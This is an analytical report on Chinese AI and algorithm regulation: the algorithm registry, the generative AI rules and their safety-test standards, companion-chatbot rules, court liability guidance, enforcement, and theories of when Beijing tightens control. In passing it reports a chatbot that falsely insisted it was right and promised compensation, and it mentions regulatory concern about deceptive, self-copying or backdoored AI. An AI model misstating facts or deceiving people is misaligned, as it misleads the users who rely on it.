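China has long kept registers of many things, from construction projects to the colours of cars. In 2016, after Wei Zexi's death, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a register of algorithms because outsiders could not tell whether Baidu had altered search results for money. An expert whom the CAC consulted on the 2022 rules also pointed to New York City's public directory of algorithms. That directory helps citizens monitor their government by covering software that city agencies use, whereas China's register covers software that companies use, and most of the information goes only to the government.

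*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese registry with a British one. Chinese companies have to describe the algorithm, the product it serves, the number of monthly users and the protections for young people. They also complete a self-assessment using one of seven templates. The assessment focuses on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy for recommendation systems, and on national security, misinformation and harmful content for generative AI. The public sees only a short summary, which the CAC releases in batches of Word documents with no way to search them all at once.

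By November 2025 the registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, but three-quarters of the organisations had registered only one. About 87 per cent of the entries were for generative AI, leaving roughly 740 for recommendation, search, ranking, filtering and work scheduling. The registry is now used mainly for a technology its creators hardly had in mind. It can also make companies visible early. DeepSeek's first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company became famous.

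The registry has become stricter in practice than on paper. The rules allow a company to file after it launches a service, and require the CAC to accept any complete application within 30 working days. But Pi and colleagues describe the system as approval before launch, because an unregistered service risks removal and some app stores ask for a registration number before they will list an app. Local governments also encourage registration. Shenzhen, for example, pays subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file.

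It is harder to say whether officials understand what they receive. Early on, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms to CAC officials using metaphors and simple language. The detailed templates suggest that the regulator has learned a lot since then. But Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify submissions this detailed. The researchers did not try to measure whether the registry makes algorithms safer or fairer.

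### Did the feeds change?

The CAC's enforcement figures are very large, but they mostly cover posts and accounts. In a December 2026 article translated in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026), CAC director Zhuang Rongwen reports that more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. He also quotes Xi's warning that the Party cannot stay in power for long if it fails "the test posed by the Internet". Zhuang, who signed the algorithm rules, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

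Some campaigns have targeted algorithms more directly. In November 2024 the four agencies behind the rules began a three-month drive against information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, unfair pricing and excessive pressure on delivery riders. The CAC has since turned to AI. The law firm Merits & Tree lists a February 2026 action against false content without AI labels. In July the CAC announced that the first phase of another campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items, according to the firm's July digest.

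Users can now turn off algorithmic recommendations, but there is little sign that they spend less time scrolling. *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?* (Peng, 2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, presents two commentaries from the Chinese press. In July 2026 ByteDance's apps accounted for more than 40 per cent of the time people spent on China's top 50 platforms, up over 7 percentage points from a year earlier. Users of its short-drama app, Hongguo, watch for an average of 150 minutes a day. One commentator, Pan Gaofeng, complains of a gap between "rules on paper and products in practice". He wants platforms to put the off switch on the first screen and, when a company files an algorithm, he wants regulators to check whether it encourages excessive use.

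The rules have banned addictive recommendation models since 2022, and the CAC can fine companies for using them. But ByteDance earns its money from people's attention, and the ban seems to have cost it very little. Its short-drama app Hongguo did stop giving viewers credits for watching and added reminders to rest. Commentator Jin Taiyan points out that changes at one company are not an industry-wide shift.

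The results may be uneven partly because some duties are much easier to check than others. An official can open an app and see whether the trending list contains the right stories. But the official would need internal data, and the skill to interpret it, to find out whether engineers have designed a feed to keep people watching or a delivery system to put pressure on its riders. The registry could in principle provide some of that information, but the CAC's experience and political incentives both lead it to focus on content.

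In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, sees China's approach as a success. Zhang writes that regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios", and build each rule on the last. For example, the labelling rules that China issued in 2025 extend those on deepfakes. This approach was reasonable for recommendation algorithms because their harms appeared in public and built up gradually. The CAC could therefore spend almost four years learning about the technology and correct its early attempts.

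## How strict are China's rules on generative AI in practice?

The CAC took almost four years to regulate recommendation algorithms, but it had binding rules on chatbots less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could move quickly because it already had a registry and several years' experience dealing with technology companies. Its first draft required a level of accuracy that no developer could have met. The final rules are much less strict, except on political content.

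### From draft to final text

The CAC published the draft on 11 April 2023, and the final version appeared three months later. The table compares a translation of the draft, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August.

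| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, as well as services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China only |
| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure its veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Companies must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
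| Forbidden outputs | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies must stop the output promptly, correct the model and tell the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service | Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines where no higher law applies | 10,000–100,000 yuan | None; the authorities may warn a company, order corrections or suspend the service |

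A language model writes whatever its training makes likely, whether or not it is true, and it learns from more text than anyone could check. Providers therefore cannot guarantee that its output and training data are accurate, as the draft Measures required, so the final version requires them only to make an effort. Removing the draft's fine made less difference, because the fine was small and the Measures still refer to laws with much heavier penalties. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover.

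The narrower scope matters most for frontier AI. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, an exclusion the law firm Han Kun (2023) also noted. The Chinese wording of the draft was ambiguous on this point, but the final text is clear. A company may train a model of any capability and use it internally without filing it under these rules.

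The political limits hardly changed between the draft and the final text. Both forbid content that promotes subversion, separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. The final text drops a ban on anything that might upset "economic order or social order", but adds one on harming the nation's image.

The changes came after unusually open criticism. Sun and Zeng describe in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* how companies and lawyers commented publicly on the draft before the consultation closed on 10 May. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals to soften particular clauses, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). Large companies lobbied more quietly, above all Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users that March. Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor who praises China's step-by-step approach, titled one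 analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

Seven agencies signed the final rules. The CAC, China's internet censor, was listed first and the NDRC, the planning commission, second, followed by the ministries of education, science, industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. Singer and Sheehan think the order is meaningful because Chinese officials treat it as a measure of influence. The CAC had drafted the rules alone, but the NDRC, which is responsible for economic growth, now had a formal stake in them.

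### Getting a chatbot approved

The draft rules required a security assessment "before" a company offered its service. The final text omits that word, but in practice a chatbot still needs approval before launch. The company has to file its algorithm with the registry and complete a separate, more demanding filing for generative AI services, which includes a report on the model's safety. A company that only builds on a model already on file can usually complete a lighter registration with the local internet regulator.

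*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the standards committee TC260, set out what the report must show. A national standard with almost the same numbers replaced it in November 2025. Zhang Linghan is a named drafter of both documents, and DeepSeek joined the companies that worked on the later one.

The company starts with the training data, sampling each source before and after collecting from it. It must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and it then filters everything it keeps. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it should update monthly. One bank has at least 2,000 questions that test for unsafe answers. The other two have at least 500 each, one for questions the model should refuse and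 one for questions it should answer.

The company then runs these tests:

| What it tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
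| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test makes censorship harder because its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A model that changes the subject whenever politics comes up would fail, so blocking keywords is not enough and developers have to train the model to give acceptable answers.

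But companies write their own test questions, and under TC260's 2024 document they could also do the assessment themselves. Senior managers, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report. A company that failed a requirement could explain what it had tried and how it planned to comply later, and a lenient regulator could approve a poor model on that basis.

The CAC seems to check the models themselves as well as the paperwork. Singer and Sheehan write that specialised CAC teams audited companies' models, focusing heavily on the models' answers to politically sensitive questions. Approval also took time at first. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public only on 31 August 2023, more than five months after its limited release.

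The pace then picked up. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and had announced a total of 346 by the end of March 2025. The algorithm registry lists many more generative AI algorithms, but these have passed a less demanding check. The CAC does not publish the services it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

Singer and Sheehan suggest two reasons why officials may have relaxed. One is that officials appear more confident that companies can control what their models write. The other is that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a stray remark about Tiananmen does less political damage than a post that millions of people share.

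### What the questions are about

The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2025 standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups. It sets a minimum number of questions for every risk, but a minimum number of keywords only for risks in the first two groups. Adding up these minimums gives a rough measure of the standard's priorities.

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions in the main bank | Minimum keywords |
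|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | None |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | None |

These minimums suggest that the test is less political than its reputation, but they may understate its political content. They require slightly more questions on discrimination than on socialist values, a category that also includes pornography and the promotion of violence. However, they account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company chooses the rest knowing what the CAC's auditors care about. The minimum number of keywords for each risk is also twice as high for socialist values as for discrimination.

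No risk on the list concerns weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system acting on its own. A company could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but it is not required to. A model could therefore pass every test without anyone checking whether it can help design a pathogen.

In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the 2025 standard leaves the advice out. TC260 may have wanted the standard to include only things an assessor can check, since its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework covers the same dangers. But the approval process relies on the standard rather than the framework.

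The new standard contains some useful security measures. Companies must look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve users. The standard's American translators say it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

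### Law as a signal to industry

Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that observers have paid too much attention to what these rules restrict. A law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, by showing people what the state wants and helping them coordinate. The legal scholar Richard McAdams called this the "expressive power" of law. Zhang believes this power is especially strong in China, where Party policy stands above the law and companies study each new rule for clues about what the leadership intends.

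On this reading, the government used the Interim Measures to signal to companies that the crackdown of 2020–22 was over and that they could safely invest in AI. The text supports this interpretation. Article 3 promises "tolerant and cautious" supervision, and Article 6 calls for public training-data platforms and shared computing power. These clauses create no enforceable rights, but they set priorities for ministries and local governments.

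Zhang also explains why the government would regulate lightly. It not only makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American controls on chip exports and a weak economy made strict rules look more expensive. Discrimination, lost jobs and breaches of privacy had not yet become a threat to political stability. She concludes that the rules "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". She thinks they may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but that accidents or even disasters could follow if regulation falls too far behind.

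Her own evidence shows this leniency has limits. By February 2023 the authorities had barred Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT through their apps, and Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Measures took effect. She describes the pre-launch assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had, and attributes China's early start on AI regulation mainly to fear of losing control over public debate.

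Her argument is therefore convincing on consumer protection but weaker as a description of the whole system, because China built demanding controls and used them mainly for what the Party feared most. The Measures let users complain to regulators but create no new right to compensation. However, a company cannot lawfully offer an unlicensed chatbot to the public.

### Could the same system catch other dangers?

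China already requires companies to submit models for testing before the public may use them, a power few governments have, and hundreds of services have been through the process. TC260 could add weapons and cyberattacks to its list of risks by revising a standard, without waiting for the legislature. Singer and Sheehan point out that regulators learned from the earlier algorithm rules which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible, and they should learn the same from the generative AI rules.

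China would also have reasons to want such an extension. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that binding safety rules for frontier developers would serve the Party's own interests, since a global disaster would hurt China and its rulers too. It adds that a Chinese law at least as strong as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, would give more weight to Beijing's calls for international cooperation.

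Adding a new category to the list would be easier than testing for it. Regulators could not rely on companies to write the questions, because few employ people who know which facts about a pathogen are dangerous. The pass mark would have to be much higher than 90 per cent. Testers would also need to watch what a model does when it can run code and use the internet, which a bank of questions cannot show. The CAC has little experience with this kind of testing.

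A harder problem is that companies file only at the end of development, so the filing cannot catch a dangerous model kept for internal use or stolen before launch. The Measures also do not mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Suspending a developer's chatbot does not remove the copies of its model that others have already downloaded.

### Labels and artificial companions

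China has extended its controls on generative AI twice since 2025, but neither extension covers weapons or loss of control. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels are visible, such as a line reading "AI-generated", while others are stored in a file's metadata, where software can find them. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of who received it. The rules make deception easier to trace but don't limit what a model can do.

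The 2026 rules on human-like companion services are a bigger step because they address a psychological harm. Chatbots that play a friend or lover can encourage lonely people to depend on them. The final version softened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened protections for children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The final rules ban virtual partners for minors and require a parent's consent for children under 14.

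According to a legal commentary from the University of Cologne, the rules require a company to show a pop-up warning when it detects that someone is becoming dependent on the service, and to show every user a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The company may not keep a conversation going to stop someone from leaving. It needs a security assessment when it launches the service, makes a major technical change, or passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

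These rules are the best evidence that the CAC can adapt its approval system to a danger that has little to do with forbidden speech. But emotional dependence was already visible among ordinary users, and a regulator can check for the pop-up by opening the app. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is not visible in that way, and opening the app will not reveal it.

### Who pays when a chatbot causes harm

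On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on how judges should handle disputes over AI. They create no new law, but lower courts can be expected to follow them. The general rule is ordinary fault liability, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Someone harmed by an AI system must usually prove that its developer, provider or user was at fault. When deciding fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the parties took and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

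Chinese courts now do not hold a company liable just because its chatbot gave a wrong answer. In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and invited him to sue. He did, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang. The April 2023 draft rules would have required the answer to be true.

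The Supreme People's Court justified the fault rule partly as a way to avoid discouraging innovation in a young industry, which fits Zhang's account of Chinese AI law. But the guidance also gives individuals some protection. Under it, making a recognisable avatar of someone or imitating their voice without consent violates their rights, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. A company that ignores proper notice of such content may have to pay for the harm. In copyright cases, judges may order a developer to produce records of its training data, although the court left open whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful.

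The guidance could matter for more dangerous systems because the court's official commentary expects more care from developers and providers, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous (Yablonskaya 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The standard is stricter still for robots and other AI with a physical body. These expectations give companies a reason to keep autonomous systems under control. But a court can act only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and no damages award would be large enough to cover a catastrophe.

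### What the CAC enforces

Enforcement in 2026 has been extensive and has focused mostly on content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors. Beijing's regulators told platforms to better detect new variants of banned material, and Shanghai's regulators pressed platforms to audit themselves.

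The campaign also reached the companies that make the models. According to the CAC, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened checks on their chatbots' training data and outputs. Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers began rechecking apps already in their app stores. Few regulators elsewhere could get so many large companies to change their products in one campaign.

The CAC has begun to pursue breaches of procedure as well. According to HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026), the cases the CAC published on 15 September included failures over AI labels and security assessments. Another case involved an intermediary that provided access to large models. Such intermediaries matter for safety because a developer cannot easily watch for misuse if it does not know who its users are.

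## What explains when China tightens rules and when it loosens them?

Chinese regulators blocked a news app in 2018, softened their draft rules on chatbots in 2023 and pressed the largest AI companies to tighten their content checks in 2026. Scholars have proposed at least five explanations for such changes: scandals, bad news that reaches the leadership late, leaders' confidence in the economy and in Chinese technology, the influence of experts and companies, and the Party's control of information. Most rules have more than one cause, but the explanations lead to different expectations about how China will handle frontier AI.

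### Rules that follow a scandal

Wang and colleagues call China's changes to its genome editing law "event-driven". They start from the pacing problem, the gap between the arrival of a technology and the arrival of rules to control it. Regulators rarely know enough to act in time, so they set minimal limits or wait. He Jiankui's announcement prompted legislators to change several branches of law within about two years.

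Joy Zhang's *Lost in Translation?* (2017) describes a less flattering version, "post-hoc pragmatism", in which regulators wait for criticism, usually from abroad, then look for a quick administrative fix to that complaint and avoid any wider debate about values. Her main evidence comes from stem cell treatments. In 2009, after foreign criticism of Chinese clinics, the health ministry put stem cells in its riskiest class of medical techniques and gave institutions until 31 October to apply for approval. It set no penalties, and at least 200 hospitals kept offering unproven therapies. In 2012 the ministry halted all unapproved work, but three months later *Nature* found businesses still charging patients thousands of dollars. After Wei Zexi's death in 2016, the ministry suspended risky treatments, which hurt civilian laboratories even though the police hospital that had treated Wei was outside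 the ministry's control.

The ministry could act quickly when it had a single technique to restrict. In 2003, a conference abstract reported a pregnancy in China from an embryo made by transferring genetic material between eggs. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the ministry swiftly issued guidelines banning the technique.

Peng and colleagues believe that Chinese biotechnology policy has since become precautionary, but Joy Zhang's *Governing at speed?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Besides the six-year-old girl who died after a gene-editing treatment, a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died in a separate gene therapy trial. Both trials had institutional approval. The girl's hospital ethics committee judged her death "definitely related" to the treatment, yet public recruitment for the trial continued. Foreign media exposed both deaths about a year after they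 happened. After eight years of reform following a famous scandal, ethics committees still lacked the authority to stop a trial.

However, China also makes new rules without a scandal. Wang and colleagues describe the Biosecurity Law as a reaction to the gene-edited babies, but the legislature had put it on its five-year plan two months before that scandal. The CAC also regulated chatbots before one had embarrassed China. In Zhang Linghan's account, regulators step in once an application causes "tangible social concerns", which can be much smaller than a scandal.

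### Bad news that arrives late

Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) describes a fuller mechanism, which she later named the "dynamic pyramid". Its three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

China's top leaders have great power but little specialist knowledge, so they leave most decisions to agencies. Because officials' careers depend on their superiors, agencies avoid confronting companies in an industry the leadership is promoting, and they pass little bad news upwards. Companies lobby to keep regulation loose, and censorship suppresses public complaints. Problems grow until the leadership has to intervene. Agencies then compete to show loyalty and to take powers from one another, and neither courts nor companies do much to restrain them. News of the economic damage is also slow to reach the leadership, so it loosens the rules late and abruptly, just as it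 tightened them.

Online lending between individuals followed this pattern. The number of lending platforms rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, with no regulator clearly in charge. Then Ezubao, one of the largest, turned out to be a fraud that had taken almost 50 billion yuan from more than 900,000 people, and protests broke out in 34 cities. The banking regulator introduced a full set of rules in 2016. By late 2020, regulators had closed almost the entire industry.

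Angela Zhang also applies the model to China's slow, then drastic, response to COVID-19. Dali Yang (2026) notes in *China’s public health emergency response reforms after the Wuhan outbreak* that China had built automated alerts and several extra channels for detecting disease after SARS, so a lack of equipment cannot explain the delay.

### The campaign against technology companies

The best-documented example began with Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Ant arranged consumer loans using money borrowed from state banks, and China's central bank wanted it to hold more capital against losses. In an interview with The Wire China, Angela Zhang says the central bank had been tightening its rules on such companies since 2018. Ant called itself a technology company, which helped it avoid financial regulation and reach a valuation of about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's.

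In late October 2020 Ant's founder, Jack Ma, attacked Chinese financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators took the matter to the top leaders. 48 hours before trading was due to start, the leaders cancelled Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history.

Other agencies then began acting against companies they had left alone for years. Since 2015, Alibaba had been making merchants choose between its site and a rival's, and its competitor JD.com had complained. On Christmas Eve 2020 the market regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, which lost more than $100 billion in market value the next day. Four months later the regulator fined it $2.8 billion. Its shares rose 7 per cent, apparently because investors had feared worse, Angela Zhang told Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*.

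In July 2021, during its review of DiDi, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the company's app. By the end of the year, DiDi had announced it would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Also in July, the Party and the State Council ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profit and barred them from raising money on the stock market. The rules destroyed most of an industry worth tens of billions of dollars.

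The campaign lasted about 18 months and cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. It had little effect on competition. Alibaba and DiDi lost some market share, but hardly any new companies entered the market, and the cost of complying with data rules fell hardest on small companies. In early 2022 the leadership signalled that it was easing off. Regulators then had a new reason to hesitate, because investors were so nervous that a draft rule on video games set off a market panic in December 2023.

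Private tutoring fits the model least well. Angela Zhang herself links many policies of this period to a desire to reduce inequality, which was the leadership's own goal rather than a crisis officials had hidden from it.

A rival explanation for the lenient years is that the government chose to leave companies alone. Lizhi Liu, whose work is discussed in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, calls this early approach to e-commerce "strategic nonregulation". For AI, a reliable way for engineers to report dangers could bring earlier action if leaders don't know about them, but it would change little if leaders know and have decided that growth matters more. The Ant case partly fits both explanations, because the central bank saw the danger early but could not stop the company until Ma's speech brought in the leadership.

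### Confidence and growth

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's top leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is sound, and loosen it when they feel behind. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

From 2017 to early 2020 the economy grew by about 6.5 per cent a year, and leaders thought Chinese AI had to catch up. They invested heavily in it and made few rules. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.

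In the second period, from 2020 to late 2022, the authorities tightened control. They cracked down on technology companies, and the CAC wrote its rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Economic growth fell to 2.3 per cent in 2020 and rebounded to 8.4 per cent in 2021. Chinese companies dominated the global market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI.

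ChatGPT then showed how far behind Chinese developers were. Economic growth was only 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and new American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. From late 2022 to early 2025 the authorities softened the chatbot rules, delayed a general AI law and gave the planning commission more influence.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to the best American ones, ended that period in early 2025. It restored leaders' confidence, but the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and growth had moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, so their pattern no longer clearly predicted whether China would tighten or loosen its rules.

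The dates do not fit this explanation as neatly as the periods suggest. The authorities cancelled Ant's share offering when annual growth was only 2.3 per cent, although the recovery had begun by then. They started easing the crackdown in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so the shock of its release cannot have caused that change. Growth and technological confidence also seem to have pointed in different directions from 2017 to 2020, when growth was solid but China felt behind. Leaders chose leniency in those years, which hints that technological confidence matters more than growth. If so, we would expect China to have tightened its rules after DeepSeek's success.

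China did tighten some rules. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some of the company's employees gave up their passports. A mid-2026 discussion on the Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State* also mentioned exit bans on leading AI researchers, a small state stake in DeepSeek with voting rights, and the unwinding of the start-up Manus's sale to Meta. These measures keep talent and technology in China but do not limit what anyone may build. Angela Zhang, one of the guests, argues that Beijing still regulates generative AI lightly but treats robots and other physical AI very differently.

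Another recent policy suggests that China also tightens rules when its economy is weak. Caixin Global (2026) describes a new list of 49 practices that online platforms must avoid, part of a campaign against ruinous competition. Officials see these limits as a way to help the economy.

It is also hard to say how confident Chinese leaders now feel. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan says AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about", but the article also describes China as well behind the United States in computing power and data centres.

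### Who shapes a rule on its way up

Sheehan focuses on lower levels of the hierarchy. He describes Chinese policymaking as a funnel. Ideas enter from Party ideology, public complaints and foreign debates. Scholars and companies argue over them, and ministries write the ones that remain into binding regulations. This is how the CAC's rules came to reflect a magazine article about delivery riders and include a term invented by Tencent.

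Angela Zhang's research contains similar examples from outside AI. Alibaba and Tencent sent reports on the draft E-Commerce Law to Xi and the premier through informal channels. After three public consultations, legislators dropped or weakened many of the duties the draft had placed on platforms. An early version of the ride-hailing rules would have required companies to give drivers labour contracts, but the final version let them use other agreements. Companies could not stop the crackdown, but they kept some influence over the law while it was under way. In November 2020 the antitrust regulator published draft guidelines that would have made it easier to prosecute platforms, then removed the most controversial provisions.

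Evidence from the life sciences is mixed. Bioethicists helped write the rules on genome editing, but much of the expert attention came after the scandal. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* counts fewer than 10 Chinese articles on the ethics and regulation of the subject in 2015 and 205 in 2019. Joy Zhang cites the bioethicist Wang Yanguang as saying that health regulators considered public debate an inefficient way to govern.

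Two current debates should show how far this kind of influence extends. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that fear of unemployment caused by AI has spread over two years from the public to policy experts and, as far as he can tell, to senior officials. Slowing frontier AI has much less support. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a slowdown as "fearmongering". But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that most Chinese experts were sceptical rather than hostile, and that some influential ones were interested in a slower pace.

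Sheehan's account explains the wording of rules better than their timing. Almost any Chinese rule can be traced to some scholar or company, so his funnel model is hard to disprove unless one looks for the ideas before the rule appears.

### The Party's hold on information

A fifth view is that the authorities act early and firmly when a technology threatens the Party's control of information, but are much more relaxed about other harms. Information control was a central aim of all three of China's main AI rules up to 2023, according to Sheehan, and it determined the scope of the registry those rules share.

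The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* describes a divided system that strictly controls information but has industry-friendly rules on other matters. Enforcement supports this description. Regulators approved 11 companies within two weeks of the chatbot rules taking effect, and Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that they had not investigated any for breaches of data or copyright law.

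The timing of the deepfake rules also supports this view. The CAC finished them in November 2022, well after the leadership had begun to relax its pressure on technology companies, so content control was still tightening while economic regulation loosened.

The desire to control information cannot explain why China criminalised the implantation of edited embryos, halted reactor approvals or closed tutoring companies. Broadening the explanation to cover any threat to the Party's authority, including angry investors and unemployed graduates, would make it fit nearly every rule and predict very little.

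Leaders might also come to see loss of control over AI as a threat to their own rule. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown and may not signal a change of policy.

### How the explanations fare

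The table compares the explanations with the earlier cases. Singer and Sheehan wrote about AI policy, so their account cannot be tested against the cases from biology and heavy industry.

| Case | Scandal | Late information | Confidence and growth | Experts and companies | Hold on information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | Fits, though the main regulation took almost seven years | Partly: officials missed the danger, but no overreaction followed | Cannot be tested | Fits on principles, less on who could block a project | Fails |
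| Biosecurity Law | Partly: planned earlier, sped up by COVID-19 | Fits the outbreak better than the law | Cannot be tested | Partly: legislators and agencies changed the draft | Fails |
| Rail, nuclear and car accidents | Fits | Partly: sudden halts, but orderly restarts | Cannot be tested | Cannot be tested: too little evidence | Fails |
| Recommendation algorithms | Partly: fits the clause on riders | Fails: Party media raised the problem early | Partly: the rule came in a confident period, the app ban in a lenient one | Fits | Fits, except for riders and shoppers |
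| Deepfakes | Partly: a viral clip and app, but no disaster | Fails: regulators acted early | Partly: the final rule came as growth fell | Fits | Fits |
| Technology companies, 2020–22 | Partly: a speech set it off after years of complaints | Fits, except for tutoring | Partly: confidence was high, but the dates are awkward | Partly: companies softened texts but could not stop the campaign | Mostly fails |
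| Generative AI | Fails: rules came without a scandal | Partly: explains the leniency, not the speed | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Angela Zhang developed her explanation from the technology crackdown, and Singer and Sheehan drew theirs from the AI rules, so each case is a poor test of the explanation it inspired. The best independent support for the late-information explanation comes from COVID-19, and the best for the scandal explanation comes from the industrial accidents.

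Whether a technology threatens the Party's control of information is the explanation that fails outright in the most cases in the table, but it best predicts which technologies the authorities regulate before anyone is badly hurt. Deepfakes and chatbots posed that threat, whereas embryo editing did not. Frontier AI is hard to classify because the same model can both give a politically unwelcome answer and help someone attack a power grid. The record suggests that the authorities will act early on the first danger and much later on the second.

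### Forecasts for frontier AI

Angela Zhang predicted in 2024 that China would regulate AI loosely until "something really bad happened". Singer and Sheehan expected that a stronger economy might bring more control. The more specific forecasts below, including their time limits, are inferences from the five mechanisms.

- If scandals drive regulation, China will not set costly limits on what companies may train or use internally until an accident embarrasses it. It will then ban the specific act within about two years, as it did with implanting edited embryos. A costly limit adopted without such an accident would refute this forecast. So would a notorious accident in China followed by two years without a binding rule.
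- If late information is the main problem, a serious accident will set off a campaign by several agencies against companies that had nothing to do with it. A retreat will follow within about two years. A measured response that lasted would refute this. It would also count against the forecast if officials learned of a dangerous model from a confidential report and stopped it before it harmed anyone.
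- If confidence and growth matter most, controls on frontier models will tighten when Chinese developers are level with American ones and the economy is healthy. They will loosen when both conditions disappear. Expensive safety limits imposed in a slump, with Chinese developers clearly behind, would refute this forecast, as would looser rules during a boom in which they led. It makes no clear prediction when the two conditions point in opposite directions.
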